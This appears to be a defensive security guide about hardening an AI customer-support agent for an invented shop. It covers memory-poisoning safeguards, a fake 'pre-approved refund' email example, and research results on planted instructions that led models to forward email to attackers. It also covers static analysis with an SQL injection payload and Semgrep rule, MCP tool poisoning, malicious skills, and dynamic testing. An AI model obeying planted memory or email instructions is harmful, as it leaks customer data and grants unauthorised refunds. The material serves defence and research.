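The shop destroys each Python sandbox when its task ends, so a hostile spreadsheet can't leave anything there for the next task. But the support agent's notes on customers are meant to carry information from one session to the next. Saving a note is a memory write, and it needs a check outside the model, just as a refund does.

### Four kinds of memory

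A language model doesn't remember earlier sessions by itself. The harness stores text and later puts some of it back into the context. The stored text is usually one of four kinds:

| Kind of memory | Example at the shop | How a bad entry gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation summary | A short version of a long exchange about one order | The model condenses an email and drops who made each claim |
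| Saved fact | "Prefers email to phone" | The model records a customer's claim as a fact |
| Retrieved document | The returns policy, or an old email that a search finds | Somebody adds or alters a document |
| Instruction file | Rules on tone and refunds that load at every start | The agent, or an attacker acting through it, edits the file |

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which automatic summaries kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints that users had set. It also cites a study of instruction files in which 84 to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness, so those rules only advised the model. The agent should not be able to edit instruction files, because a bad line there would load in every session.

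### Why a bad entry does more harm than a bad message

A hidden instruction in an email normally affects only the session in which the agent reads it. If the agent saves the instruction as a note, it returns whenever the agent reads that note. Researchers call this memory poisoning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that deleting the email doesn't remove the instruction, because the planted entry stays in memory.

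Companies already try this for marketing. In February 2026 Microsoft reported more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts told a user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* adds that emails and documents, both of which the support agent reads, can carry the same kind of prompt.

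The record of where a saved entry came from also tends to be lost. The harness can mark an incoming email as a stranger's text, but the agent then rewrites the claim in its own words, and *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) points out that the result reads like the agent's own harmless note. According to *The Price of Safety* (2026), retrieval ranks memories by similarity to the request, regardless of whether they are trustworthy, so a convincing false note can rank as high as a true one.

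Shared memory spreads the harm to other people. If one email leads the agent to save a false note that the courier is on strike, and every session reads that note, the agent could give wrong delivery advice to the next day's 100 customers. The cause would be hard to find afterwards because, as Chu notes, the injection looks like a normal write and its later use looks like a normal read, so no single session contains evidence of both.

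### The write check, step by step

The model may propose a note, but it supplies only a type and a value. The harness fills in everything else from the task record:

```
function save_note(proposal, task):
    try:
        if proposal.fields != {"type", "value"}:     return REFUSE
        if proposal.type not in NOTE_TYPES:          return REFUSE
        rule = NOTE_TYPES[proposal.type]
        if not rule.allows(proposal.value, task):    return REFUSE
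        note = new_note(proposal.type, proposal.value)
        note.proposer = task.agent
        note.sources  = task.everything_read
        note.customer = task.customer
        note.expires  = today + rule.lifetime
        note.status   = HELD if proposal.type == "remark" else ACTIVE
        notes.add_version(note)
        return note.status
    on any error:
        return REFUSE
```

The harness records who proposed each note because a note from an employee deserves more trust than one from the agent. Employees should write their notes through a separate form so that the agent can't pass off its own notes as theirs.

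The `sources` field records the note's provenance (where it came from) by listing every email, document and tool result the model had read when it proposed the note, since any of them could have influenced it. The note gets no more trust than the least trusted item on the list. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule. The harness has to build the list from its own records, because an email can contain the words "saved by the manager". Shah and Kathrotia cite a test of a simple provenance check that trusted such text. A single line from an attacker got past the check in most of the cases it would normally have caught.

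This rule can mark too much as untrusted. Once the agent has read one email from a stranger, everything it writes in that session counts as untrusted, even a note based on the shop's own records. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted text separately.

The harness can also sign each note, which prevents anyone from slipping one directly into the database. *SMSR* (2026) reports that signatures stopped every unsigned entry in its tests. But a signature doesn't show that a note's content is true, and the harness will also sign a poisoned note if the agent itself saves it. SMSR therefore answers each request several times, with random memories left out, and takes the majority verdict. The system cut the success rate of attacks in which the agent wrote the poisoned note from 65.3% to 5.3%.

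The `customer` field limits the note to one customer. The model can't choose which one, so an email from one customer can't create a note about another. A company that runs one agent for several businesses needs the same separation between those businesses, called tenants.

The type and value decide what a note can express. The shop needs only four types:

- a contact preference, which must be email, phone or post
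- a delivery preference, from a list of five options such as "ring first"
- an open complaint, which consists of one of this customer's order numbers and one of the five complaint types
- a remark of up to 200 characters

None of the fixed-choice types can grant a permission or change an instruction, so the model can express either only in a remark. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) calls narrow write policies the simplest first line of defence. Fixed choices are more reliable than a filter that looks for suspicious wording, because a poisoned note often reads like an ordinary fact.

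Notes that seem harmless individually may also cause harm together. For example, one note could say that a customer belongs to the care plan, and another that care-plan members needn't send photographs. *MemPoison* (2026) warns that checking entries one at a time misses this kind of attack, as well as entries that stay dormant until a particular request activates them. Limiting entries to fixed choices gives an attacker fewer pieces to combine.

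Remarks go into quarantine, so the agent can't read them until an employee approves them. *MemSentry* (2026) describes a similar check that accepts, reviews or quarantines each memory operation before it takes effect. At the shop, an employee already reads every draft reply and can review any remark alongside it, with the source email on the same screen. If 10 of 100 daily messages produce a remark and each remark takes 20 seconds to review, this adds just over three minutes a day.

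A larger company might want code to release some remarks. *Before It Persists* describes a system that stores observations as evidence and promotes them to beliefs only when they are well supported, independent and free of conflict. Independence is the difficult condition for the shop, since five emails from one customer count as one source. The design in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) also keeps untrusted candidates apart from trusted memory, and the harness can promote only structured entries with little authority. According to the paper, this makes memory less expressive.

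Each type of note has an expiry date because true notes go out of date. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which memory that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed, while memory that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate. The shop could keep preferences for a year, and complaints and remarks for 30 days. Reading a note shouldn't extend its expiry date, or an attacker could keep a false one in memory by writing in once a month.

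Finally, `add_version` keeps the old note when a new one replaces it, so the shop can restore it. Restoring the whole database to last Monday would also remove every legitimate note written since then, so it is better to search the `sources` field for the hostile email and withdraw everything that came from it. The search has to cover every copy. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) found that four models often saved one malicious document under several names, so deleting one entry could leave the attacker's address in another. The shop should also remove the email from anything the agent can search, and log the withdrawal.

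### The check at reading time

A note can pass the write check and still be false, so the harness checks again when a session begins. It selects only active, unexpired notes about the current customer, then ranks them by relevance. If a second agent starts using the notes, they need another check. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) includes one, but warns that forged provenance can defeat its checks.

The harness should show the model each note's source and date, for example "from the customer's email of 30 November". This helps the model interpret the note, but it can't prevent misuse. Leong prefixed recalled text with a label saying it came from sandboxed memory and was "not validated". Two OpenAI models each still followed the stored instruction in all 50 runs.

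The main rule for reading memory is that a claim stored there never authorises an action. The refund check from the earlier section follows this rule because it uses the order database and the courier's record, not the agent's notes. A note may affect what the agent proposes, but not what the check allows. If a manager wants to pre-approve a customer, the approval belongs in a table that only managers can edit.

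Values stored in memory can be dangerous too, such as an email address that an attacker planted for later use. Li and colleagues' system refuses a tool call containing an identifier that is missing from the request and appears only in memory entries with too little authority. The shop's refund tool avoids this problem because it has no destination field.

### An email that claims pre-approval

Suppose a customer named Colin Marsh emails on Monday about a scratched stool. His email ends with a paragraph that looks like an internal memo. It says that his account review is complete, that he is pre-approved for refunds, and that the assistant should save this to his notes.

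The model is fooled and proposes a note with the type "refund status" and the value "pre-approved". The harness refuses the note because no such type exists. The model then proposes a remark, "This customer is pre-approved for refunds", which the harness accepts but holds. The employee who reviews the draft reply to Marsh sees the remark next to his email and rejects the remark.

Suppose the employee is in a hurry and approves it. On Thursday Marsh claims that a £48 mirror arrived cracked, but sends no photograph. The agent reads the remark and proposes a refund. The courier's record shows that the parcel was delivered, so the policy check sends the request to a manager. The approval screen takes its facts from the shop's databases, so it doesn't show the remark.

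| Missing step | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Permitted types | "Pre-approved" becomes an active note on Monday, and the agent drafts a promise of a refund |
| Provenance | The reviewer can't see that the claim came from Marsh, and nobody can find related notes later |
| Confinement to one customer | A note that says "customers are pre-approved" reaches everyone's sessions |
| Quarantine | The remark reaches the agent on Thursday before anyone has read it |
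| Expiry | The claim still affects the agent's replies two years later |
| Versions | The shop can't restore a true note that a false one replaced |
| Separation of memory from authorisation | Marsh gets £48 back and keeps the mirror, and no one at the shop makes a decision |

Only the last omission directly costs money. It could happen if a developer made the refund check skip review for any customer whose notes contain "pre-approved", to save managers' time. If attackers planted that note on enough accounts, they could take £1,000 a day, the refund service's daily limit.

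### Evidence that memory loses its source

The failure in the invented shop example is common. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, built 350 pairs of agent histories. In each pair, the same claim appeared once as the user's own statement and once from a source that couldn't authorise its later use, such as a tool result or a third party's report. They tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing products, on seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one claim from an unauthorised source was saved in a way that implied more authority than its source had. The remaining combination avoided this only because it saved none of those claims.

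On average, the error affected 17.8% of the unauthorised claims. This understates the problem because the systems left out 74% of these claims altogether. When Zhan and colleagues changed one set of instructions to require the model to keep the claim, the error rate rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. Telling the model to preserve the speaker and any uncertainty cut the rate to 9.9%.

Agents then received the saved claims and a later task that needed them. Without source information, they took the prohibited action in 50.3% of cases and the permitted one in 49.4%, so they couldn't tell the two apart. Adding the source in ordinary prose cut prohibited actions only to 40.5%. A general warning that memory might be unreliable halved the rates of both prohibited and permitted actions, so it made agents more cautious but no better at distinguishing between them.

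Structured authority labels worked much better. With correct labels, the agents took 5.8% of the prohibited actions and 53.9% of the permitted ones. One model, GPT-5.4 mini, still took 33.1% of the prohibited actions, which is a good reason to have code enforce the labels. When a model assigned the labels automatically in a test of the whole process, prohibited actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, and task success stayed at about 40%. The true rate on similar cases could still be as high as about 1%, and nobody in the test tried to fool the labeller.

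Li and colleagues did include attackers. They label each claim with its kind, its authority and whom it covers. The five kinds, from weakest to strongest, are description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. The agent treats a claim at the level of its kind or of its source's authority, whichever is lower. If an outside document states that a customer is pre-approved, the claim is a permission by kind, but its source has only the authority of a description, so the agent may use it only to answer what the document said.

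The table gives their results with GPT-5.6-terra on a benchmark of 2,999 scored attacks. "Requests remembered" is the share of users' explicit requests to remember something that the agent later answered correctly.

| Defence | Attack success | Requests remembered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 75.9% |
| A-MemGuard, which compares memories with each other | 13.1% | 70.3% |
| TMA-NM, which withholds everything derived from outside content | 2.7% | 9.6% |
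| SAFE-Mem | 2.6% | 86.3% |

Withholding all outside content gives good security but makes memory almost useless, because most of what users want remembered comes with that content. SAFE-Mem stored the injected claim in 38% of attacks but seldom retrieved it for a request it could harm. Rewriting the attack texts to get past the labels raised the attack success rate by at most 1.4 points on the three models tested. Li and colleagues wrote those rewrites from fixed templates, so a persistent attacker might do better.

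A team that copies these labels must first consider who its users are. In most of Li and colleagues' tests, the agent's user may grant permissions. But the support agent takes requests from anyone with an email address, so customers should have authority only over their own preferences.

Li and colleagues also tested memory shared by several users. One user asked a medical-records agent ordinary questions that planted misleading records in its memory, so that it would fetch the wrong patient's data for another user. The agent wrote code for the wrong patient in response to 72.4% of the victim's questions, but the check on tool calls blocked all of it. Giving each user a separate memory also stopped every attack, but harmless questions lost access to 71.4% of the memories they would have used. The shop would lose far less by separating memories, because one customer's delivery preference is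 no use to another.

### Defences that worked on some models and failed on others

Leong tested a four-session attack that relies on an instruction stored in the agent's memory. In the first session, the agent searched a document store for compliance rules to save and found a fake memo with an instruction to copy all outgoing email to an outside address. The next two sessions were unrelated. In the fourth, a user asked the agent to send a project update by email, and the attack succeeded if the agent sent mail to the attacker.

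The main experiment had 5,040 runs, half of them without an attack, and compared six defences on nine open-weight models. Every model saved something in every attack run. On the seven models whose results held up in later checks, the attack succeeded every time against five of the six defences. Filters on the user's message didn't check the memo, because it came from the document store. Small classifiers that checked the memo classified it as ordinary policy. Security rules in the system prompt, including a ban on sending to addresses the user hadn't supplied, also made no difference.

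Removing the tool that recalls saved facts cut attack success to 0% on those seven models, but it failed on three others that Leong ran through a cloud service. Mistral Large 3 sent the email in 39 of 40 runs, gpt-oss-120b in 22 and GLM-5 in 13. These models could no longer retrieve the saved rule, so they searched the document store and found the memo again. In further tests on two OpenAI models, no attack worked in 905 runs with document search also turned off, although Leong collected those runs before fixing a fault in the memory tool.

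Whether a ban in the prompt worked also depended on the model. Leong told two models not to act on forwarding instructions stored in memory. GPT-5.1 followed the ban in all 50 runs, and GPT-4.1-mini followed it in none.

In October 2026 Leong ran the attack on 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with no defences in place. Seven sent the email in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so in some runs. A model that sends nothing in one test may still be vulnerable. GPT-5.4 sent nothing in 40 runs when the user asked only for a draft, but when the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send it, the attacker received a copy in all 20 runs.

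Whether a run leaked seemed to depend heavily on what the model had stored. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, 11 of the 17 runs with a plain forwarding instruction in memory ended in a leak. None of the other 23 runs did, where memory held a warning, a request to verify the rule, or no mention of the address. This is only a correlation in a small follow-up, but it supports controlling the form of a note when the agent writes it.

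All of these runs used essentially one fake memo and simulated tools, in a document store so small that most searches returned everything in it. The percentages therefore don't predict how often a real agent would leak data. The runs still show that a defence has to cover every route to the same text, including search.

### Comparing memories with each other

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes looking for memories that disagree with the rest. The system retrieves several memories for each request and has the model reason from each one separately. It drops any memory that leads to an unusual line of reasoning and saves that reasoning as a "lesson" to check future plans against. The idea is attractive because some entries look harmless until a particular request arrives. The paper's example is "always prioritize urgent-looking emails", which sounds sensible but could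 lead the agent to prioritize a fraudulent email.

The paper's headline result, a cut of over 95% in attack success, applies to one stage of the medical-records test, where the share of attacks that succeeded at retrieval fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The success rate of complete attacks fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and the retrieval method. When attackers planted memories through ordinary questions, success fell from about 67% to about 25%. These are real improvements, but the tests used GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model, both now old.

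Later tests of A-MemGuard were less favourable. Li and colleagues, who have a competing system, found that it reduced attack success on GPT-4o-mini only from 49.8% to 41.0%. With five reworded copies of the same false claim in memory, attack success was 68.1%, because the false claims had become the majority. *MAFIA* (2026), which presents a new attack, also reports a serious weakness. In a test of that attack on medical records, A-MemGuard's published code flagged 72 to 81% of the poisoned records that the agent retrieved, but also 41 to 48% of the legitimate ones.

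A majority vote works particularly badly for the shop because almost everything in Marsh's notes comes from Marsh. He can create a consensus by sending several emails.

### Releasing without persistent memory

The shop could avoid most of this work by releasing the agent without persistent memory, but it would still need to limit what the agent can search. If the agent can reread old emails, a hostile one can mislead it again, as the fake memo did in Leong's tests, though the email at least still carries its sender's name.

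How much users lose when an agent can't read its memory depends on the task. With memory off, the agents tested by Zhan and colleagues took no prohibited actions but also completed no tasks. That result overstates the usual loss, because every task required a value stored only in memory. In Leong's runs without an attack, removing the recall tool had no effect on whether the agent attempted its task, but that task didn't need memory.

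The support agent falls between these cases. Without notes, it could still look up orders, but customers would have to repeat their preferences and explain long-running complaints again. If 20 of the day's 100 messages continue an earlier complaint and each customer spends two extra minutes explaining it, customers lose a total of 40 minutes a day. That is a nuisance, but much less serious than a false note that nobody notices for months.

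The shop should probably release its agent without letting it write notes. Customers can set contact and delivery preferences on their account page, and an employee can handle complaints that run over several weeks. If customers complain about repeating themselves, the shop can add the three fixed-choice note types, then add remarks once employees have time to review them. An agent that works on the same software project for months needs memory much more, so its developers have a stronger reason to build the full check before release.

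## Static analysis of agent code and its dependencies

The support agent's order lookup should return only the current customer's orders, but one careless line in its code can make it return every order in the shop. Static application security testing (SAST) finds such lines by searching source code without running it. A scan often takes only seconds, so the shop can repeat the scan after every change.

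### From a source to a dangerous operation

Many SAST rules follow data through a program. A source is where data an attacker could influence enters the code, and a sink is an operation that can do harm if it receives the wrong data. The analyser marks data from a source as tainted and keeps the mark when the code copies the data, joins it to other text or passes it to another function. If tainted data reaches a sink without first passing through a sanitiser (code that makes the data safe for that sink), the analyser raises an alert.

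In an ordinary web application, the sources are mostly form fields and web addresses. In an agent, every tool argument is a source, because a stranger's email may have shaped it. So is any other model output that the code goes on to use. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), which describes a system for finding flaws in tool servers, treats tool arguments this way. The main sinks are familiar from older software:

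| Sink | What an attacker could do | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command | Run extra commands | Call a fixed program with a list of arguments, without a shell |
| Code evaluation | Run any code | Accept only a simple data format, or use the sandbox |
| Database query | Read or change other people's records | Send the values separately from the command |
| File path | Read or overwrite other files | Resolve the full path, then check that it is in the permitted folder |
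| Web request | Reach internal machines or send data out | Allow only listed sites, through a proxy |

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) lists prompt templates, memory writers and the code that loads add-ons as additional sinks in agents.

A sanitiser has to suit its sink. Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*, give the example of HTML escaping, which makes text safe to display on a web page but doesn't make a secret safe to send. When their scanner can't determine what a function does, it keeps the taint on the function's return value.

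### One flaw, its rule and its repair

Suppose the shop's developer writes this tool, in which the task record supplies the customer and the model supplies only `product`:

```python
@tool
def find_orders(product):
    customer = current_task().customer
    query = ("SELECT number, product, status FROM orders "
             f"WHERE customer = {customer} AND product = '{product}'")
    return database.execute(query)
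```

If the model supplies `lamp`, the tool returns Dana Okoro's lamp orders. But a hostile email could lead the model to supply `lamp' OR 'a'='a`. The first quotation mark ends the product name, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Databases evaluate AND before OR, so the condition is true for every row, and the tool returns all the shop's orders. The policy check would probably allow the call, because the tool is permitted and the argument is text.

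This rule for Semgrep, a widely used analyser, catches the flaw:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: tool-argument-in-database-command
    mode: taint
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: A tool argument becomes part of a database command.
    pattern-sources:
      - patterns:
          - pattern: |
              @tool
              def $TOOL(..., $ARG, ...):
                  ...
          - focus-metavariable: $ARG
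    pattern-sinks:
      - patterns:
          - pattern: database.execute($COMMAND, ...)
          - focus-metavariable: $COMMAND
```

The source is any argument of a function labelled `@tool`, and the sink is the command text of a database call. Semgrep follows `product` into `query` and from there into the call. To repair the tool, the developer sends the values separately:

```python
    return database.execute(
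        "SELECT number, product, status FROM orders "
        "WHERE customer = ? AND product = ?",
        (customer, product))
```

The database now treats the whole string `lamp' OR 'a'='a` as a product name and finds no match. The alert disappears because the sink covers only the command text, not the values passed separately. The shop should keep the flawed version as a test file so that it can detect if the rule stops working.

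Other repairs can look complete but fail. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. Markdownify, a tool that converts web pages to plain text, had a server-side request forgery flaw, which let an attacker make it fetch pages from inside the server's own network. A contributor changed the code to refuse private IP addresses and anything other than ordinary web links, but a user pointed out that attackers could still bypass the check. For example, a public domain name can point to an internal machine. An analyser that accepted the check as a sanitiser would wrongly report the tool as safe.

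An analyser's list of sanitisers is therefore worth reading. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a free scanner for agent code that gives each alert a confidence score. Alerts inside tool functions start at 0.90. A sanitiser multiplies the score by 0.20, and the scanner hides anything below 0.30. The scanner counts Python's type check as a sanitiser. By those figures, a line checking that `product` is text would cut the score to 0.18 and hide the flaw, even though the injected product name is also text.

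### The gap at the model

Suppose a customer types a hidden instruction into the gift message on an order. One tool returns the message to the model, which then puts part of it into another tool's argument. The source code contains both tools but doesn't show this connection, because it is made inside the model. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the static analysers Semgrep and CodeQL don't treat a model's reply as a source of untrusted data, so they can't trace data that passes through it. Through one flaw in OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant, an attacker could send a message containing a command to print the machine's password file. If the model turned the message into a tool call, the agent ran the command.

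The safe assumption is that any tool's output can become any other tool's argument. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* makes a similar assumption because nobody can determine, in general, whether text a model read influenced what it wrote. An agent with five tools has 25 such routes, counting those from a tool back to itself, but the developer doesn't have to list them. The Semgrep rule above covers every route into a database command because it treats each tool argument as hostile, regardless of what the model read.

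This assumption produces false alarms. Xu and colleagues examined 353 pairs, each with one input to a prompt and one dangerous operation later in the same program. Human reviewers judged that an attacker's text could reach the operation from the input in 110 of them. A tool that assumed it always could would catch all 110 but also raise 243 false alarms, so only 31% of its alerts would be right. If the shop got 16 alerts at that rate, about five would be real. A developer could check all 16 in a day, but a company with 2,000 alerts would need a way to sort them.

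Xu and colleagues sort a model's inputs by what the model does with them, such as copying, summarising or ignoring them. Their system, PRISM, drops the inputs the model ignores and checks whether the output can reach the dangerous operation. Its best version found 94% of the real cases, and 73% of its alerts were right. The danger was greatest where the model wrote code or shell commands. More than 85% of the possible cases there were real, compared with none of the 11 where it only summarised. A team with too many alerts could start with those involving code and commands. But PRISM classifies inputs by how models handled ordinary examples, and an attacker would look for text that the model handles differently. The shop has few enough tools to keep the safe assumption that any input can affect the output.

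*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, an offline auditor that traces both copied text and text that only influences the agent's choices.

### Secrets, permissions and prompts

A scanner can find passwords and keys without any tracing, by looking for known formats and for strings too random to be ordinary text. It should search prompts as well as code and configuration, because an attacker may get the model to repeat its system prompt. If the shop finds a working key, it should revoke the key as well as delete it, since the project's history will still contain a copy.

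A short script can check that the configuration matches the decisions the shop has made. It can confirm that the sandbox command still includes `--network=none` and `--runtime=runsc`, and that no service runs as an administrator unless it needs to. It can also list every `@tool` function and fail if one has no entry in the policy, or if a tool that moves money or contacts customers has no approval rule.

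The screen where an employee reads a draft is another sink, because an image link in the draft can leak customer data. A SAST rule can flag code that displays model output as HTML without escaping it. Another can flag code that inserts untrusted text into the system prompt, where the model is more likely to treat it as the operator's instruction.

General-purpose analysers miss many flaws in agent software. On a benchmark of 42 such flaws, the scanner Agent Audit found 40, Bandit (a Python security scanner) found 11 and Semgrep found 10. Zhang and colleagues built both Agent Audit and the benchmark, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. But Semgrep found none of the 10 flaws in configuration files for tool servers and only one of the 12 exposed credentials. Agent Audit also raised six false alarms, while the other two raised none.

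### Tool servers and the Model Context Protocol

Many agents get tools from other companies through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Suppose the shop's courier offers an MCP server for tracking parcels. The server sends the shop's harness the name, description and arguments of each tool, and the harness puts them in the model's context. When the model requests a tool, the harness passes the call to the server, which runs it and returns the result.

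If the server runs on the courier's machines, the shop can't scan its code, but it can and should scan the tool descriptions, because the model reads this outside text when choosing what to do. An attacker who controls a server can hide instructions in the descriptions, an attack researchers call tool poisoning. A scanner can look for suspicious phrases, such as an order to conceal something from the user, but an attacker can reword them.

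Ordinary coding mistakes are better documented. Shi and colleagues, who described the Markdownify flaw, collected 53 known vulnerabilities in 45 open-source MCP servers, and 81% of them involved untrusted data reaching a dangerous operation. They propose adding warnings to tool descriptions, and with these in place, attackers succeeded only 0.13% of the time in their tests. The warnings could help a team waiting for a supplier to fix its code, but the flaw remains and the protection depends on the model.

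The protocol also has an optional annotations field, which can mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Only 325 of the 1,856 tools that Shi and colleagues examined used it, so the shop should decide for itself which tools need approval.

### Downloadable skills

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. The agent follows the instructions and runs the scripts with its own permissions, so a scanner has to check the instructions as well as the code. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analyses 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. In 86% of them, the user or agent first had to install a fake prerequisite. The shop's sandbox would block the download, but a developer trying the skill on a laptop might not have that protection.

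Skills that are harmless alone can also be dangerous together. In an example from Gandhi and colleagues, a backup skill copies passwords and keys to a shared folder, and a debugging skill uploads recent files from that folder to a public site. A malicious web page could lead an agent to run one after the other. The researchers scanned 1,587 public skills and found two combinations with real flaws. One linked a skill that retrieves past conversations to another that posts on Slack. A team should therefore scan its whole set of skills each time it adds one.

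### Pinning versions and reviewing changes

A clean scan applies only to the version the team scanned, so the shop has to pin each component by recording its exact version and a cryptographic hash of its files. Installation then fails if anyone has replaced those files. The shop has to pin indirect dependencies too, and Aurelius and Vitruvius point out in *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks* that agent frameworks bring in hundreds of these. It should also record where each component comes from, because the Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to legitimate ones.

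The shop should copy any skill it uses into its own repository. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports seven abandoned GitHub repositories that a stranger could have taken over. Marketplaces still linked to these repositories for 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 installations.

Pinning doesn't work for a server on somebody else's machine. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public MCP registry in August 2026 and found that 51% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed their description, packages or network address. According to their registry entries, 370 of these servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the protocol doesn't notify existing users of them. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so a version number can't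 show whether a tool's description or actions have changed.

The shop can keep an approved copy of the courier's tool list. Each time the harness connects, it compares every name, description and argument with that copy and disables any tool that differs. If the courier adds a tool for redirecting parcels, the agent can't use it until an employee has reviewed it. OpenAI recommends the same for any new action that an update exposes. If an existing tool that took only a parcel number now also takes a customer's order history, the reviewer should find out why.

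This comparison can't detect a change in the code if the description stays the same. The shop should therefore send the server only parcel numbers and treat its replies as untrusted. If the refund check gets its parcel records from this server, the shop should suspend automatic refunds whenever the host changes, until somebody has confirmed the move with the courier.

A bill of materials lists everything that went into a release. The support agent's list includes the model, the system prompt, the policy file, the approved tool list, the sandbox image and every software package, each with its version and source. When researchers announce a flaw in a package, the shop can search the list instead of its machines. Aurelius and Vitruvius would also record each tool's owner, its risk rating and the agents allowed to use it. A shop with one agent can keep all this in a single file beside the code.

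### What large scans have found

Estimates of how many public skills are dangerous differ widely, and they measure different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the skills scanned, while *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports that only 0.16% of a larger collection were malicious. The higher figure includes careless practices, such as unpinned packages, as well as deliberate theft. The lower figure covers only skills that behaved suspiciously when run and that two reviewers then independently judged malicious.

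*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) also scanned agents themselves. Across 67 agent projects, it found 23,866 sensitive operations and signs that outside data could reach 41% of them. The table compares these results with those of *MalSkills* (2026) and the earlier studies, including how many findings manual checks confirmed.

| Study | What it scanned | What the scanner flagged | What held up |
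|---|---|---|---|
| Cui | 67 agent projects | 23,866 sensitive operations | Of 22 behaviours reproduced, 1 confirmed flaw and 1 pending |
| Kraishan | 14,353 MCP servers | 4,719 findings | 165 of 294 checked (56%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 skills | 26.1% of skills | 87% precision on a hand-labelled sample |
| Gandhi and colleagues | 1,587 skills | 59 flaws within single skills | 53 (90%) |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 skills | 4,287 possibly malicious skills | 157 (3.7%) |
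| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 skills | 620 possibly malicious skills | 400 (65%) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180 skills | 2,887 flagged cases re-examined | 15 still suspicious (0.5%) |

Cui's remaining 20 behaviours had working safeguards. A dangerous operation is therefore a reason to look at the code, but it doesn't prove the code is flawed.

Holzbauer and colleagues' low figure is also easy to misread, because they checked whether each flagged skill matched the GitHub project around it, and a malicious project with consistent documentation could pass. The check also required a GitHub project, and ClawHub hosts its skills itself. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 manually confirmed malicious skills from a scan of ClawHub and the most popular skills on another marketplace. *MalSkills* reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills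 on three marketplaces that already scan their listings.

Kraishan found no tool poisoning in any of the 14,353 servers, whereas Liu and colleagues cite earlier research that found it in 5.5% of servers. Different detection methods may explain much of the gap, since Kraishan's patterns could catch only undisguised instructions. Popularity was a poor guide to safety, because a server's number of GitHub stars had almost no correlation with its number of findings.

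Source code also may not show how a server's owner has configured it. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 running MCP servers tested lacked OAuth, a standard way of controlling access.

### What should block a release

Developers will soon switch off a scanner that keeps blocking releases over false alarms. Kraishan's hand-checked sample gives some idea of which simple pattern rules are reliable enough to block a release. About 93% of the alerts for unpinned dependencies were correct, compared with 38% for exposed secrets and 17% for command injection. Kraishan recommends tracing the data flow before asking anyone to review the less reliable kinds of alert.

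Agent Audit's blocking level depends on its confidence in an alert, but severity also matters, since an uncertain alert about a shell command can be more serious than a certain one about a log file. The shop has few enough tools that it can hold a release for every serious alert until a developer fixes the code or records why it is safe. An unpinned package is usually a minor fault, but it should also block a release because it takes a minute to fix.

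| Subject | Blocks the release | Only warns |
|---|---|---|
| Tool arguments | One reaches a shell, code evaluation or a database command | One reaches a log file |
| File paths and web requests | The tool runs outside the sandbox and has no suitable check | The sandbox already limits the tool |
| Secrets | A working key anywhere in the project | A known placeholder |
| Permissions | A tool has no policy entry, or a required approval rule or sandbox option is missing | A permission that no task has used for months |
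| Packages and skills | No pinned version, a hash that doesn't match, or a serious known flaw in code the agent uses | A newer version is available |
| Tool servers | An unreviewed change in a tool's description, arguments or host | A vague or sales-like description |
| The scan itself | It crashed or skipped files | It took longer than usual |

Sales-like descriptions deserve a warning because, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

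Each exception needs an owner and an expiry date, because a later change can make it unsafe. For example, a developer might dismiss an alert because `product` can only be a name from a fixed list. If someone later changes the schema to accept any text, the exception should lapse and the alert should block the next release.

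## Dynamic testing of the running agent

A scan of the shop's code can confirm that the refund service contains a check for expired tokens, but not that the copy running on the server applies it. A scan also can't predict what the model will do with a hostile email. To find out, the shop has to attack a running copy of the agent with two kinds of test. Dynamic application security testing (DAST) sends hostile requests directly to the web pages and services around the model. Planted-content tests put hostile text where the agent will read it during ordinary work, then check what the agent changed or sent.

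### Attacking the interfaces directly

An intruder can reach parts of the support agent without going through the model. They include the customers' web form, the page where managers approve refunds, the refund service and any tool servers. *MCPGuard* (2025) points out that remote MCP servers can have the same flaws as other web services. The shop should test each interface for at least three faults:

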